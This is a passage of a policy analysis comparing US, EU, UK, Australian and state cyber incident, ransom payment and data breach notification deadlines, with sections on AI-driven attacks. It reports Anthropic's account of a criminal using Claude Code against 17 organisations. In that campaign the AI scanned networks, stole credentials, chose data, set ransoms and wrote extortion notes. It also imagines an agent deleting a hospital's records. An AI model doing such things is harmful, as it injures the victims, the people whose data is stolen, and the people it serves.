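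If the threat is still active, CISA must review the report immediately for details that could help others defend themselves. It can then send these out as a warning, without naming the victim. Although the law sets many other deadlines, it doesn't give CISA a fixed number of hours to send the warning. If CISA takes a week to interpret a report, receiving it two days sooner makes little difference to other utilities. CISA must also publish a quarterly report on what it has learned from all the submissions together.

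CIRCIA protects companies so that they will report frankly. It exempts their reports, including voluntary ones, from the federal Freedom of Information Act and its state, local and tribal equivalents. A court can't admit a report as evidence, and no one in a lawsuit can demand drafts that the company wrote solely to prepare it. Nobody can sue a company merely for submitting a report.

Regulators can't use information to punish a company if they obtained it solely through the company's report. But if a state regulator learns the same facts from a newspaper, a former employee or its own inspection, it can act on them. Prosecutors may use reports against the attackers, and agencies may use them to respond to threats of death or serious economic harm. A government may also draw on reports when it writes new cybersecurity rules.

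### If a company does not report

The proposed rule has no fine for missing the 72-hour deadline. Its enforcement procedure is a series of steps for getting the information from the company.

When CISA has reason to believe that a company failed to report, it starts by sending a request for information. The reason may be a news story or the agency's own analysis. The U.S. Code calls this step "engaging the covered entity directly". The company can't appeal the request.

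If the company doesn't answer by the date in the request, or answers inadequately, CISA's director can issue a subpoena, but no sooner than 72 hours after the company received the request. The director can't delegate this decision. The company has seven days to appeal, and the director also decides the appeal.

If the company ignores the subpoena, CISA can refer the matter to the Justice Department, which can ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. A company that disobeys the court may be held in contempt. CISA can also refer federal contractors to officials who can bar them from government work. Anyone who knowingly lies in a report can face criminal charges.

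The protections are meant to give companies a reason to cooperate early. Information that CISA obtains by subpoena does not get these protections, and the director may pass it to prosecutors or regulators to use against the company. But under CISA's proposal, an answer to the first request has almost the same protection as a report filed on time. A company could therefore stay silent, hope that CISA never hears of the attack, and still be protected if it replies fully to the request. It would be breaking the law, and a contractor might lose government business, but for many companies the legal penalty for waiting looks small.

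The U.S. Code exempts state, local, tribal and territorial governments from the whole enforcement procedure, although they still have to report. If the city owns the water utility in the example, CISA can't subpoena it. CISA must publish yearly counts of its requests, subpoenas and referrals to the Justice Department, so Congress will be able to see how often the agency uses its powers.

### Reporting in stages

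CIRCIA has one fixed deadline for the first report, and that report has to be both a warning and an explanation. The EU's NIS2 directive separates the two. Its reporting duties have these stages:

- Within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, the organisation sends an early warning. It has to say whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act, and whether other countries could be affected.
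- Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it sends a fuller notification with a first assessment of the severity and impact, and any technical traces it has.
- Within one month of that notification, it sends a final report that describes the incident in detail, including the likely root cause and what the organisation did about it. If the incident is still going on, it sends a progress report instead, and a final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

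The authority can ask for updates between reports. It must also give the organisation initial feedback and, if asked, advice on limiting the damage, within 24 hours of the early warning where possible. So the early warning can help the victim as well as others.

Under NIS2, the water utility would send a few lines by 10:00 on Tuesday, a fuller account by 10:00 on Thursday and an explanation of the cause about a month later. Under CIRCIA, CISA might hear nothing until Thursday. The utility would then send updates as it learned more, but it would have no deadline for explaining how the attack had happened.

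Staging eases the conflict between early reports and informed ones. A single report needs a deadline that is rather late for a warning and rather early for an explanation. With stages, an organization can send the warning before it finishes its analysis, and correct earlier mistakes in the final report. But staging also means more paperwork. A utility with two IT staff has to write to the authority twice in the three days when it can least spare them, and an early warning with no technical detail may not help anyone else much. On balance the European design seems better, provided the first form is short. CISA can't copy it in full, because Congress forbade it to require an incident report sooner than 72 hours.

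NIS2 is a directive, so it binds companies through national laws, which many member states failed to pass by the October 2024 deadline. A hospital group with sites in several EU countries may therefore face slightly different versions of the same duty.

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is separate from the British cyber-extortion proposal, would introduce a similar first two stages, with an initial notification within 24 hours and a full one within 72. Both would go to the sector's regulator, with a copy to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The existing UK regulations, from 2018, require a single notification within 72 hours and focus on incidents that have disrupted a service. The bill would extend reporting to some incidents that could have a significant impact but haven't yet had one, such as an intruder taking control of a power company's network without switching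 anything off.

The bill would also cover data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT, and would require them to tell customers likely to be affected by an incident. The government introduced it in the House of Commons in November 2025, and it had its second reading in January 2026. Many of its duties depend on further regulations, so Parliament's approval alone would not start the new deadlines.

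### Whether AI attacks are covered

Under CISA's proposal, an attack by an AI agent is reportable if the same attack by a person would be. CISA calls the attacker's method "typically irrelevant" to whether an incident is substantial. Congress had told the agency to consider how sophisticated or novel an attacker's tactics were, but CISA decided not to make this a condition for reporting. It reasoned that crude or old methods can also do serious damage, and that victims shouldn't delay a report while they study the tactics. The utility can therefore report without knowing whether a person or an AI agent changed its pump settings.

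The main exception is an intrusion through a compromised supplier, where unauthorised access alone is enough to require a report. This could matter for companies that use AI services. If an attacker broke into the firm that hosts a bank's AI assistant and used the assistant to read the bank's files, the bank would probably have to report the intrusion, even if the attacker read very little.

The proposal doesn't require malice. It defines a cyber incident as one that happens "without lawful authority", which could describe an AI agent getting into a stranger's network while working on a task. The exclusion for good-faith testing wouldn't normally help the agent's developer. It applies only when the owner of the system where the incident starts has requested the testing, and a developer can't give itself permission to test someone else's computers.

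An accident with a company's own AI agent is harder to classify. Suppose a hospital gives an agent access to its appointment system and asks it to tidy up the records, and the agent deletes them. In one of CISA's examples, a contractor misconfigures a device while doing what the owner asked and causes an outage, which would not be reportable. The hospital's case looks similar, but the exclusion covers what "an entity" does in good faith, and it isn't clear how that applies to software acting by itself. An example of this kind in the final rule would help.

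The lack of reports on failed attacks is a larger gap. An AI agent could try the same method on 1,000 water utilities and get into three. CISA would receive at most three mandatory reports and might not learn of the other 997 attempts. Requiring a report of every failed attempt would be unworkable because large networks receive huge numbers of them, so the agency will have to rely on voluntary reports and security companies to learn about them.

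### Whether the forms ask about AI

The proposed regulation doesn't mention AI, and its list of required contents has no item on whether the attacker used it. A victim who knew could say so when describing the attacker's methods. The item on who was responsible is a less natural place, since it covers "identifying information" such as contact details. CISA could add a question about AI without rewriting the regulation, because the list ends with any other information that the online form requires.

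Until the rule takes effect, private companies can use CISA's voluntary form. In August 2024, the agency moved it to a new online portal, where people can save and update reports and share them with colleagues (CISA, 2024). In a later notice, CISA proposed to replace the questionnaire, and in November 2026 it released a more detailed version. On the new form, companies report whether an incident involved malware, social engineering (tricking people into giving access), hacking techniques or an insider, according to Mascellino. They describe what they observed using the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' behaviour. CISA didn't say whether it would use this form for mandatory reports.

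None of the questions Mascellino describes is about AI, although the full form may include one. The ATT&CK catalogue doesn't make up for this very well. Since 2024 it has had an entry for attackers who obtain AI tools, but this describes their preparations, which usually take place far from the victim's network. The victim sees the result, such as a convincing email or a series of very fast logins, and ATT&CK classifies those the same way whether a person or an AI system produced them.

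A direct question about AI would take little effort to add and would let CISA count the cases in which victims had evidence of AI use. The count would be too low, perhaps by a lot, because most victims would have to answer that they didn't know. They usually have only the traces left on their own machines, not the logs of whoever ran the AI model.

### Cloud and AI companies

The proposal doesn't list AI developers, but a large one would very probably be a covered entity. It would be well above the small-business limit, and it would be hard to argue that it falls outside the information technology sector, one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. The same is true of the big cloud providers, which rent out computing power and storage.

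A smaller AI company could be covered by the criteria for technology firms. One criterion covers any company that knowingly provides software or services to the federal government. Another covers developers of software with "direct or privileged access to networking or computing resources". CISA presumably had security tools and operating systems in mind, but the phrase also seems to fit many AI agents, since an agent that can use a command line often has that kind of access. A start-up with ten employees and a popular coding agent might therefore have to report incidents.

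NIS2 explicitly covers cloud providers and data centres, but not AI developers. A company that offers a model over the internet might count as a cloud provider, depending on how it supplies the service and how national authorities interpret the definition.

Under CIRCIA, a covered entity must report only the incidents that it suffers itself. When an attack on a cloud provider harms a customer, the customer must report it if CIRCIA covers that customer. The provider must report only if the attack also does substantial harm to the provider, which can include the combined effect of many customers' problems on its business.

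If thieves copied an AI developer's unreleased model, the developer would almost certainly have to report the theft to CISA within 72 hours. But if the developer's AI agent broke into a hospital and took patient records, only the hospital would have to report it.

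## The 24-hour report of a ransom payment

A company that pays a ransom has 24 hours to report the payment, compared with 72 hours to report the attack. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) recommends tying reporting requirements to public policy purposes. The main purpose of payment reports is to trace the money.

### Why payment has its own deadline

Most attackers demand cryptocurrency, whose movements anyone can watch on a public ledger. Investigators who know which address received a ransom can see where it goes next, and may be able to seize it before the criminals convert it to ordinary money. Often only the victim can tell them the address. The U.S. Code requires CISA to work with other federal agencies to "identify and track ransom payments".

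Colonial Pipeline, which quickly told the FBI it had been attacked, paid a ransom of about 75 bitcoin in May 2021. The Justice Department seized 63.7 of them a month later. So early notice can help recover a ransom, though one recovery after a month is weak evidence for a limit of exactly 24 hours.

A payment report can also serve as a warning. CISA must immediately review payment reports, like incident reports, for links to an ongoing threat. If a gang is extorting several hospitals at once, a warning based on the first payer's report could reach the others while they are still deciding whether to pay.

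A ransom payment can also violate US sanctions. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps lists of people and groups that Americans may not pay, and some ransomware gangs are on them. A company can face a penalty even if it didn't know who was receiving the money. Knowing that it will have to explain how it checked the recipient gives a company more reason to check before paying, though a report sent after the payment can't prevent an unlawful one.

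### CIRCIA's version

Under the U.S. Code's *Required reporting of certain cyber incidents*, a covered entity must report a ransom payment to CISA within 24 hours of making it. Like the 72-hour requirement, this one will not apply until the final rule takes effect, and violating it would carry no fine.

According to CISA's proposal, companies disagreed about when a payment is "made". Their suggestions included when the victim sends the money, when it goes to the extortionist, and when any part of it has left the victim and its agents. The difference matters when a victim pays through a negotiator, because the money may leave the victim's account a day before it reaches the criminal. CISA proposed to count the 24 hours from disbursement. Its definition of a ransom payment includes "any portion" of the money, so a victim that pays in instalments should report after the first instalment.

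The report must contain, as far as the victim knows them:

- the amount and date of the payment;
- the demand, including the type of currency;
- the payment instructions, including the address that was to receive the money;
- the dates of the attack, the methods used and the flaws exploited;
- anything that identifies the attackers;
- the victim's name and contact details.

The 24-hour report requires much less than the 72-hour report. The victim doesn't have to describe its defences, the damage to its operations or the kinds of data taken. It also already has the details of the payment, because it needed them to pay. The 24-hour deadline is therefore more reasonable than it sounds.

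The duty applies even if the attack itself is not reportable. For example, if criminals threaten to flood a bank's website with traffic and the bank pays before they act, the bank has to report the payment, although the threat alone is not a reportable incident.

A victim that pays before its 72-hour report is due can cover the attack and the payment in a single report, which CISA's proposal would let it submit at any time before the 72 hours end. A hospital that discovers an attack at 09:00 on Monday and pays at 11:00 could wait until 09:00 on Thursday to report the payment, almost two days longer than if it reported the payment separately. This saves the hospital some paperwork but delays the information that investigators need soonest. If the hospital pays after sending its incident report, it reports the payment in a supplemental report within 24 hours of paying.

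Many victims hire a negotiator or rely on an insurer to pay the ransom. Such a firm may file the victim's report, but the firm itself has no duty to report the payment. It must tell the victim that the victim has to report it. Congress could have required negotiators to report too. Negotiators see many attacks by the same gangs and might notice a pattern before any single victim could.

### New York's written justification

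Under New York's financial rule, notice of an extortion payment is due within 24 hours, and a written explanation within 30 days of the payment. As quoted in Orrick's *New York Department of Financial Services Finalizes Amended Cybersecurity Regulations* (2023), the explanation must cover:

- why payment was necessary;
- what alternatives the company considered;
- "all diligence performed to find alternatives to payment";
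- what it did to comply with the applicable rules, including OFAC's.

The duty probably has most of its effect before a company pays. A bank that paid within an hour, without checking whether it could restore its systems from backups, would struggle to justify the payment in its letter. Orrick advises companies to prepare a ransomware plan that includes a policy on extortion payments and the steps for checking sanctions. Under the amended rule, a single failure to meet an obligation is a violation, so a company could be penalized just for not sending the letter. But the rule sets no standard for what makes a payment "necessary", and the superintendent doesn't have to approve the payment, so a well-advised company can presumably write a plausible justification for almost any decision.

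The duty to explain a ransom payment is separate from the victim notice, which is due within 30 days of discovering the breach. If a New York insurer discovers a theft of customer records on 1 March 2027 and pays the ransom on 12 March, it must notify the customers by 31 March and explain the payment by 11 April. An insurer that refuses to pay has to send only the victim notice, and one that pays to unlock machines that held no personal data has to send only the explanation.

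New York copied this design in its 2025 law for local governments, *Notice and explanation of ransom payment* (General Municipal Law). A town's or public authority's written explanation must also give the amount and means of payment.

New York General Municipal Law's *Reporting of cybersecurity incidents* requires local bodies to report a ransom demand as well as the incident, and to state whether they want the state's help. The New York State Senate's *New York Upgrades Its Firewall Against Cyberattacks* cites the 2022 ransomware attack on Suffolk County, which shut down systems for weeks and is believed to have cost more than $25 million to recover from. Under the new law, a county in that position would have to report the demand whether or not it paid. The public can't obtain these incident reports under the state's freedom of information law.

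### Australia and the United Kingdom

Australia allows more time but covers far more businesses. Since 30 May 2025, its Cyber Security Act 2024 has required businesses with an annual turnover above A$3 million to report a ransom payment within 72 hours. Those responsible for certain critical infrastructure must report regardless of turnover. The 72 hours start when the business makes the payment or learns that someone else has made it on its behalf. A chain of clothing shops could easily fall under this law, but would probably not have to report a payment under New York's two laws.

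The UK government plans to ban some ransom payments. *UK to enact ransomware payments ban for public sector and critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) reported on 3 December that the government would also make large and medium-sized businesses report attacks. Neither measure is in force. The Home Office's 2025 consultation suggested an initial report within 72 hours and a full one within 28 days.

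In July 2025 the Home Office also said that businesses outside the ban would have to notify the government before paying, so that officials could warn them if the money might go to a sanctioned group. This is the only one of these designs that checks for sanctions before the payment, when the check can do the most good. Officials would have to answer quickly, because extortionists often give victims only two or three days to pay.

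### When nothing is encrypted

Many extortionists now copy a victim's data and threaten to publish it, and no longer lock files. The victim's systems keep running, but backups don't help against the threat of publication.

CIRCIA's payment rule applies to ransomware attacks, and its definition of these includes extortion based on data theft alone. According to the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), the attacker must use, or threaten to use, malicious or unauthorised code or "another digital mechanism". The purpose must be to extort a ransom by disrupting a system or by acting to "compromise the confidentiality, availability, or integrity of electronic data". The definition does not mention encryption, and stealing data is enough because it compromises the data's confidentiality.

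A thief who logs in with a stolen password and downloads files may use no malicious code, but probably still uses a "digital mechanism", although the definition's only example of one is a flood of traffic. The definition does not cover an employee who walks out with a printed client list and demands money. It also excludes demands that are "not genuine", which matters when someone falsely claims to have stolen data.

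The law firm Wyrick Robbins points out that New York's financial rule doesn't define "extortion payment". The phrase's ordinary meaning covers extortion based only on stolen data at least as well as it covers ransomware. For local governments, New York General Municipal Law's *Definitions* (2025) describes an incident as an event that jeopardises "integrity, confidentiality, or availability", so stealing files counts as an incident there too.

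The written justification is harder to produce when a company pays to prevent the publication of stolen files. The company gets only a criminal's promise to delete them and can't check whether there is another copy, whereas a hospital with locked systems can argue that it paid so that it could treat its patients.

### One criminal and 17 victims

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a theft-only campaign in which one criminal used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against at least 17 organisations in about a month. The victims included government bodies, health care providers, emergency services, religious institutions, a defence contractor and a financial institution. The ransom notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, although Anthropic also says that demands occasionally exceeded $500,000. Victims had 48 to 72 hours to pay, and the penalties rose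 over time.

Claude searched for vulnerable systems, collected login details and helped the criminal get into networks. It also made choices that a gang would normally make itself. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), it decided which data to take, studied the victims' finances to set the ransom, and wrote the notes. A person started the campaign and instructed Claude, but Claude did so much of the work that the attack seems closer to AI-operated than AI-assisted. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared technical details with the authorities. In the paper, Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid.

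The payment deadlines depend on who the victim is and whether it pays, not on whether the attack used AI. The table covers four hypothetical victims of such a campaign in New York. It assumes CIRCIA's rule is in force as CISA proposed it, and that the thief took enough sensitive data to make the incident substantial. It leaves out victim notices and health-sector rules.

| Victim | If it pays | If it refuses |
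|---|---|---|
| Hospital with 200 beds | CISA: attack within 72 hours, payment within 24 hours, or one joint report | CISA: attack within 72 hours |
| Bank with a state licence | The same reports to CISA. Superintendent: attack within 72 hours, payment within 24 hours, explanation within 30 days | CISA and superintendent: attack within 72 hours |
| Town of 3,000 people, with no water system or other service that CIRCIA covers | State homeland security division: attack and demand within 72 hours, payment within 24 hours, explanation within 30 days | State homeland security division: attack and demand within 72 hours |
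| Church | None | None |

An ambulance service that served at least 50,000 people would be in the same position as the hospital. The church wouldn't have to report a payment because it isn't in a critical infrastructure sector and has no financial licence. It would still have to notify any New Yorkers whose private information the thief had accessed, even if it paid.

A criminal's payment deadline can cause the incident report and the payment report to fall due together. Suppose the hospital reasonably believes that a reportable incident has occurred as soon as the ransom note appears on its screens, and pays when a 48-hour ultimatum runs out. Both reports would then be due 24 hours after the payment, or 72 hours after the note appeared. During the first 48 hours, the hospital would have to investigate the theft, check whether the anonymous recipient is under sanctions, and decide whether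 to pay.

Claude also tailored the threats to the regulations in each victim's industry. A threat to tell the regulator no longer works once the victim has reported the attack, so victims have a practical reason to report early.

### How many victims pay, and how many report

Estimates of how often victims pay differ by source. Coveware, a firm that helps victims respond to extortion, found that 23 percent of the victims in its cases paid in the third quarter of 2025, and that 19 percent paid when the attackers had only stolen data. The security company Sophos's 2025 ransomware survey found that about half of the organisations whose data attackers had encrypted paid. Neither sample represents all victims, because Coveware's clients have professional advice, which may make them more willing to refuse, and Sophos's figure leaves out theft-only cases.

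Evidence on reporting is thinner, because companies that want to keep an attack secret are hard to survey. The best figure comes from the FBI, whose agents spent seven months inside the network of the Hive ransomware gang, where they could see whom it had attacked. In January 2023 the bureau's director said that only about 20 percent of those victims had reported the attack to law enforcement. The figure covers one gang, before any of the payment rules described here took effect, and it counts reports of attacks rather than payments. Still, it suggests that a voluntary system misses most cases.

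### Victims who refuse

Because the deadline starts with payment, victims that refuse to pay don't have to file a payment report. If Coveware's figures are roughly typical, most extortion victims refuse. The reports would then overrepresent gangs whose threats worked. They would also leave out how victims managed without paying, which may be more useful for other targets to know.

Only victims who pay have to file the 24-hour report. The usual defense of this limit is that there is no money to trace when a victim refuses, and that CIRCIA's 72-hour duty already covers refusers whose incidents are substantial. This defense is right about tracing but weaker for warnings, because a ransom note can contain a payment address and other clues whether or not the victim pays. A covered company that loses a modest amount of data and refuses to pay may have nothing to report under CIRCIA, even though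 the same gang could be threatening 20 others.

New York handles this better by requiring local governments to report the ransom demand, which adds little work for a town that is already reporting the incident. CISA could accept voluntary reports of demands from companies with no reportable incident, but only Congress could require those reports.

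## The 30-day notice to victims

Individuals hear about a breach later than governments mainly because the company first has to find out whose details were stolen, and which ones. CISA can use a report in which half the answers are "unknown", but customers need to know which of their details the thief has before they can decide whether to change a password, for example, or freeze their credit file so that nobody else can borrow in their name.

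Suppose an intruder downloads 40,000 emails from the mailbox of a payroll clerk at a New York furniture company. The company may learn of the breach within a day. Before it can notify the victims, it has to search the attachments for Social Security numbers and bank details, work out whether the R. Diaz in one spreadsheet is the Rosa Diaz in another, and find current addresses for employees who left years ago.

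### New York's limit

The statute, as the New York State Senate publishes it, requires notice only for "private information". This means information about an identifiable person combined with a Social Security number, a driver's licence number, a usable financial account number, biometric data such as a fingerprint, or medical or health insurance information. The medical and insurance categories took effect on 21 March 2025, according to the National Law Review. An email address with its password also counts. Encrypted data counts only if the intruder also got the key.

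If the furniture company lost only a list of customers' names, home addresses and purchases, it wouldn't have to tell those customers. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, traces such narrow definitions to the laws' original purpose of warning people about identity theft.

The 30 days start when the business discovers the breach. Until December 2024, a business could take whatever time it needed to determine the scope of the breach and restore its systems. The amending bill on the New York State Senate's site removes that allowance, as LexBlog also notes. The furniture company therefore has only those 30 days to search the emails. If it hasn't finished by then, it still has to notify everyone whose private information it reasonably believes the intruder saw, which may mean writing to every employee who might appear in the mailbox.

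A law enforcement agency can postpone the notice by determining that it would impede a criminal investigation. The statute sets no maximum for this delay. A business can't withhold the notice merely because it has called the police. A separate exception covers accidental disclosures by people with authorised access, if the business reasonably concludes that misuse or harm is unlikely. The business must keep a written record of that conclusion for five years.

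The letter doesn't have to say what happened or when. The penalties are modest for a large company. The attorney general can sue for victims' actual losses, and a court can also impose a penalty of up to $20 per missing notice if the company violated the law knowingly or recklessly. That penalty is capped at $250,000, which is 25 cents per person if a million people weren't notified.

### California's limit

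California's law, in force since January 2026, also sets a 30-day limit but is less strict. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 446* (2025) gives a business 30 calendar days from when it discovers or is notified of the breach. The business may take longer if the police ask it to, or "as necessary to determine the scope of the breach" and restore its systems. New York had removed almost the same wording about scope and restoration from its own law a year earlier.

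The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 446 (Hurtado)* (2025) records concerns that businesses were improperly delaying notices under the old open-ended standard. The exception for determining the scope of a breach leaves them some room to continue, because that step is often the slow one. A California furniture company still sorting emails on day 30 could argue that it had not broken the law.

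California requires notice only if someone acquired the data, whereas New York also requires it if someone only saw the data. California's law covers more types of data, including passport numbers, genetic data and records from licence plate cameras.

It also has stricter rules for the letter, which must have the title "Notice of Data Breach" and fixed headings such as "What Happened?" and "What You Can Do". The business must give the date of the breach and a general description, if it can determine them, and say whether a police investigation delayed the notice. If the business was the source of the breach and exposed Social Security or driver's licence numbers, any identity theft services it offers must be free for at least 12 months.

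### Other states and federal rules

Most states don't set a number of days. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026), a survey by a consumer group, counts 31 jurisdictions, including the District of Columbia, with open-ended wording such as "without unreasonable delay". Ten states allow 45 days and five allow 60. The survey lists five states with a 30-day limit, but Pillsbury also includes Maine, which makes six.

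| Rule | Longest wait | Counted from | Who can extend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 30 days | Discovery | A law enforcement agency |
| California | 30 days | Discovery, or notification by someone else | A law enforcement agency, or the business itself while it determines the scope or restores its systems |
| US health data (HIPAA) | 60 days | The day the organisation knew, or should have known | A law enforcement official |
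| US investment firms (Regulation S-P) | 30 days | Awareness that unauthorised access is at least reasonably likely | The US Attorney General |
| GDPR | No fixed number | In practice, awareness of the breach | No fixed limit to extend |

The health rule is slower but deals better with companies that don't look for breaches. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification to individuals* (2017), a hospital counts as having discovered a breach on the first day it would have known about it "by exercising reasonable diligence". The hospital may send its letters in several mailings as it learns more, and may telephone patients if misuse seems imminent. It must also alert the news media if the breach involves more than 500 residents of a state.

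A contractor has its own 60 days to tell the hospital, according to the current rule on eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations. A patient could therefore wait 120 days after the contractor's discovery. If the contractor is legally the hospital's agent, however, both periods start together.

New York doesn't require an organisation that has notified people under HIPAA to notify them again. Read literally, this would let a New York hospital take the 60 days allowed by federal law, although a cautious hospital would aim for 30.

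Regulation S-P, the SEC's privacy rule for brokers, investment advisers and funds, is stricter. Smaller firms have had to comply since 3 June 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Reminder* (2026) explains. If a firm can't identify whose data the intruder reached, eCFR's *Procedures to safeguard customer information* requires it to notify everyone whose sensitive information is on that system, except those it can reasonably rule out. This lets a firm meet the deadline before it has finished its review. A firm needn't notify anyone if a reasonable investigation shows that substantial harm or inconvenience is unlikely. Firms must also have policies designed to make their suppliers report a breach to them within 72 hours.

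When the SEC adopted the 30-day limit, it rejected a suggestion to start counting only once a firm had determined that the data were sensitive, because that determination could take a long time. It also refused to let local police delay a notice directly. They have to go through the Attorney General, who can grant delays of up to 120 days in total, and any further extension needs the SEC's approval. Several firms objected that a state police force might ask them not to notify victims when the federal rule required them to.

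The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also requires lenders and other financial companies that aren't banks to report breaches of at least 500 consumers' unencrypted data within 30 days. That report goes to the FTC, not to the customers, according to Data Science & Engineering Experts' *Financial Services Regulatory Deadline Tracker 2023-2026* (2026).

The GDPR requires an organisation to tell individuals "without undue delay" if a breach is likely to put their rights and freedoms at high risk. This is a higher threshold than for the report to the authority, so an organisation may have to report a breach without having to tell the people affected. But the GDPR doesn't limit this duty to listed types of data. A leak of the names and addresses of women in a domestic violence shelter would require urgent notice in Europe, but names and addresses alone wouldn't require it in New York. An organisation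 needn't notify individuals if encryption makes the data unreadable to the thief, or if it has since removed the high risk. If individual letters would take disproportionate effort, it can make a public announcement instead.

### Attacks that expose no personal data

State breach laws don't require letters to victims when an attack exposes no personal data, even if it endangers a whole town, as the hypothetical attack on the water utility's pumps might. CIRCIA reports won't inform the residents either, because the public can't obtain them.

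The GDPR goes a little further, because its definition of a personal data breach includes losing access to data. A hospital whose patient records have become unavailable may have to tell patients, even if nobody copied anything. The US health department has said since 2016 that ransomware that encrypts patient records is presumed to be a breach under HIPAA.

Even the theft of personal data doesn't always require a notice. In April 2026 attackers broke into Canvas, a learning platform that thousands of schools use. Its owner, Instructure, said the attackers had accessed usernames, email addresses and messages but no passwords, birth dates, government identifiers or financial information. Most of that falls outside New York's definition, though a message about a student's illness might not. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) found only 15 public filings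 about the breach, and these confirmed about 18,400 affected people, while the attackers claimed 275 million.

### Whether notice helps

The best-known evidence comes from Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti's *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011). States passed their breach laws in different years, so the researchers could compare changes in identity theft between states that had a law and states that didn't yet. Using complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009, they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1 percent. An earlier version, with data up to 2006, found no statistically significant effect.

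The true effect could be larger, because people who get a letter may be more likely to notice identity theft and complain about it. But some of the reduction may have come from companies improving their security to avoid having to send letters. The study also compared having a law with having none, and most of those laws had no fixed deadline, so its results are no reason to prefer 30 days to 60.

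*More Than a Suspect* (Bisogni and Asghari, 2020) used data from 2005 to 2017 and again found that the laws slightly reduced identity theft. There is also some evidence that people act on notices. In a 2016 survey by the research organisation RAND, 62 percent of those who had received a notice in the past year accepted free credit monitoring, though 44 percent had already heard about the breach from another source.

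### How long notices take in practice

Privacy Rights Clearinghouse looked at 13,729 breaches from 2020 to 2025 for which it had the dates of both the breach and the notification. Only 10 percent of the notifications came within 30 days, and the most common wait was 91 to 180 days. For notifications in California, the median was 136 days. These figures count from the breach and not from its discovery, so they show how long a thief typically has before the victims are notified, but not how many companies broke the law.

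Some waits were long even after the breach was discovered. Conduent, which handles paperwork for companies and government agencies, discovered a breach on 13 January 2025 but did not report it until between October and December. The breach affected more than ten million people, many of them through Conduent's clients, and most of those affected had probably never heard of the company.

Australian law gives an organisation 30 days to assess whether a suspected breach is likely to cause serious harm. If it is, the organisation must notify the regulator and the affected people "as soon as practicable". The most detailed official evidence about a single organisation comes from the Australian National Audit Office, which examined Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare and welfare payments. Of the 165 breaches the agency reported between 2018–19 and 2024–25, 117 (71 percent) reached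 the regulator 50 or more days after the agency became aware of them.

The 71 percent figure is about the regulator, but victims often waited too long as well. The agency aims to notify them within 10 business days of finishing its assessment. In 2024–25 it missed this target for 82 percent of the breaches in which it had to notify people. It told the auditors that it had needed time to extract data, so that names and addresses were right, and to arrange support for vulnerable customers. An earlier internal audit, however, found no clear reason in the records for the delays. After the agency set up a new mailing service in June 2025, it missed the target in only one of 13 cases in the next quarter. This is encouraging, but the sample is small.

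Victims sometimes knew about an incident before the agency did. People outside the agency reported 80 percent of its suspected privacy incidents in 2024–25, up from 42 percent three years earlier. The agency attributed the rise mainly to customers noticing fraud in their online accounts.

### What AI changes

Long before thieves had capable AI, they could use stolen data quickly. In 2017 FTC researchers invented about 100 consumers and posted their details on a website that criminals were known to use. The first attempt to use the data came an hour and a half later. When the researchers posted the details again, the first attempt came after nine minutes. Data on a public site is an extreme case, and a thief who steals records privately may take months to sell them, but 30 days is still too long to wait to protect a password.

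AI probably makes the most difference when stolen data is unsorted. Criminals can use a table of card numbers immediately, but finding the bank details and identity documents in a mailbox of 40,000 emails used to take many hours of reading, which gave the people whose details were there some protection. An AI model can find them much faster. In the 2025 campaign against 17 organisations, Claude chose which data to take and studied victims' finances, but the purpose was extortion. There is little public evidence yet on how quickly criminals turn AI-sorted records into identity fraud.

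AI may also be increasing the number of breaches. In the Hamilton County Reporter's *‘Mega breaches’ and AI drive surge in data breach notifications*, James Lee, who heads the Identity Theft Resource Center, a charity that helps victims, blames software that finds flaws faster than people can. He expected a record number of breaches in 2026. But Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which relies on government filings, counted about 10 percent fewer breaches in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025.

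The furniture company can use the same kind of AI as the thief. Relativity, which makes software for reviewing legal documents, sells a tool that finds personal data in files and links the entries that belong to one person. The company's task is harder, because a thief can profit from the first 50 bank accounts and ignore the rest, while the company has to find everyone. It also has to check the results, since anyone it misses gets no warning. Still, AI shortens the document review, which is often the longest step. The remaining work is mostly finding addresses, printing letters and setting up phone lines. That weakens the case for allowing 30 days, and especially for allowing 60.

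### Whether to shorten the period

Critics of a shorter period usually object that early notices are vague or wrong. When California considered requiring businesses to notify its attorney general within 15 days of discovering a breach, industry groups argued that this was too little time to establish even basic details and could cause "misplaced panic". Legislators changed the deadline to 15 days after the business notifies consumers. The worry is reasonable. The genetic testing company 23andMe, for example, reported a breach in October 2023 but didn't reveal its full extent until December, and it failed to tell some users that the attackers had specifically targeted their data, according to Bloomberg Law.

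But late notices are vague too. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found a specific method of attack, such as phishing or ransomware, for only 17 percent of the 2025 breaches for which it had a letter. Insurance Journal's *ITRC* (2026) reports that the Identity Theft Resource Center, which measures this differently, found that 30 percent of companies gave details in 2025, down from nearly all a few years earlier. If companies take months and still report only "suspicious activity", more time is evidently not enough to make letters informative, though California's required headings might do more.

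People may also ignore notices because they get so many. In a 2021 study by Mayer and colleagues, participants hadn't known about 74 percent of the breaches that had exposed their email addresses. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026) counts more victim notices in six months than there are people in the United States, though more than half of that count is the attackers' unconfirmed figure for Canvas, which means far fewer letters went out. The report advises everyone to assume that their data is already exposed and freeze their credit. Someone who follows this advice has less need for a letter about a stolen Social Security number, but still needs to hear about a stolen password.

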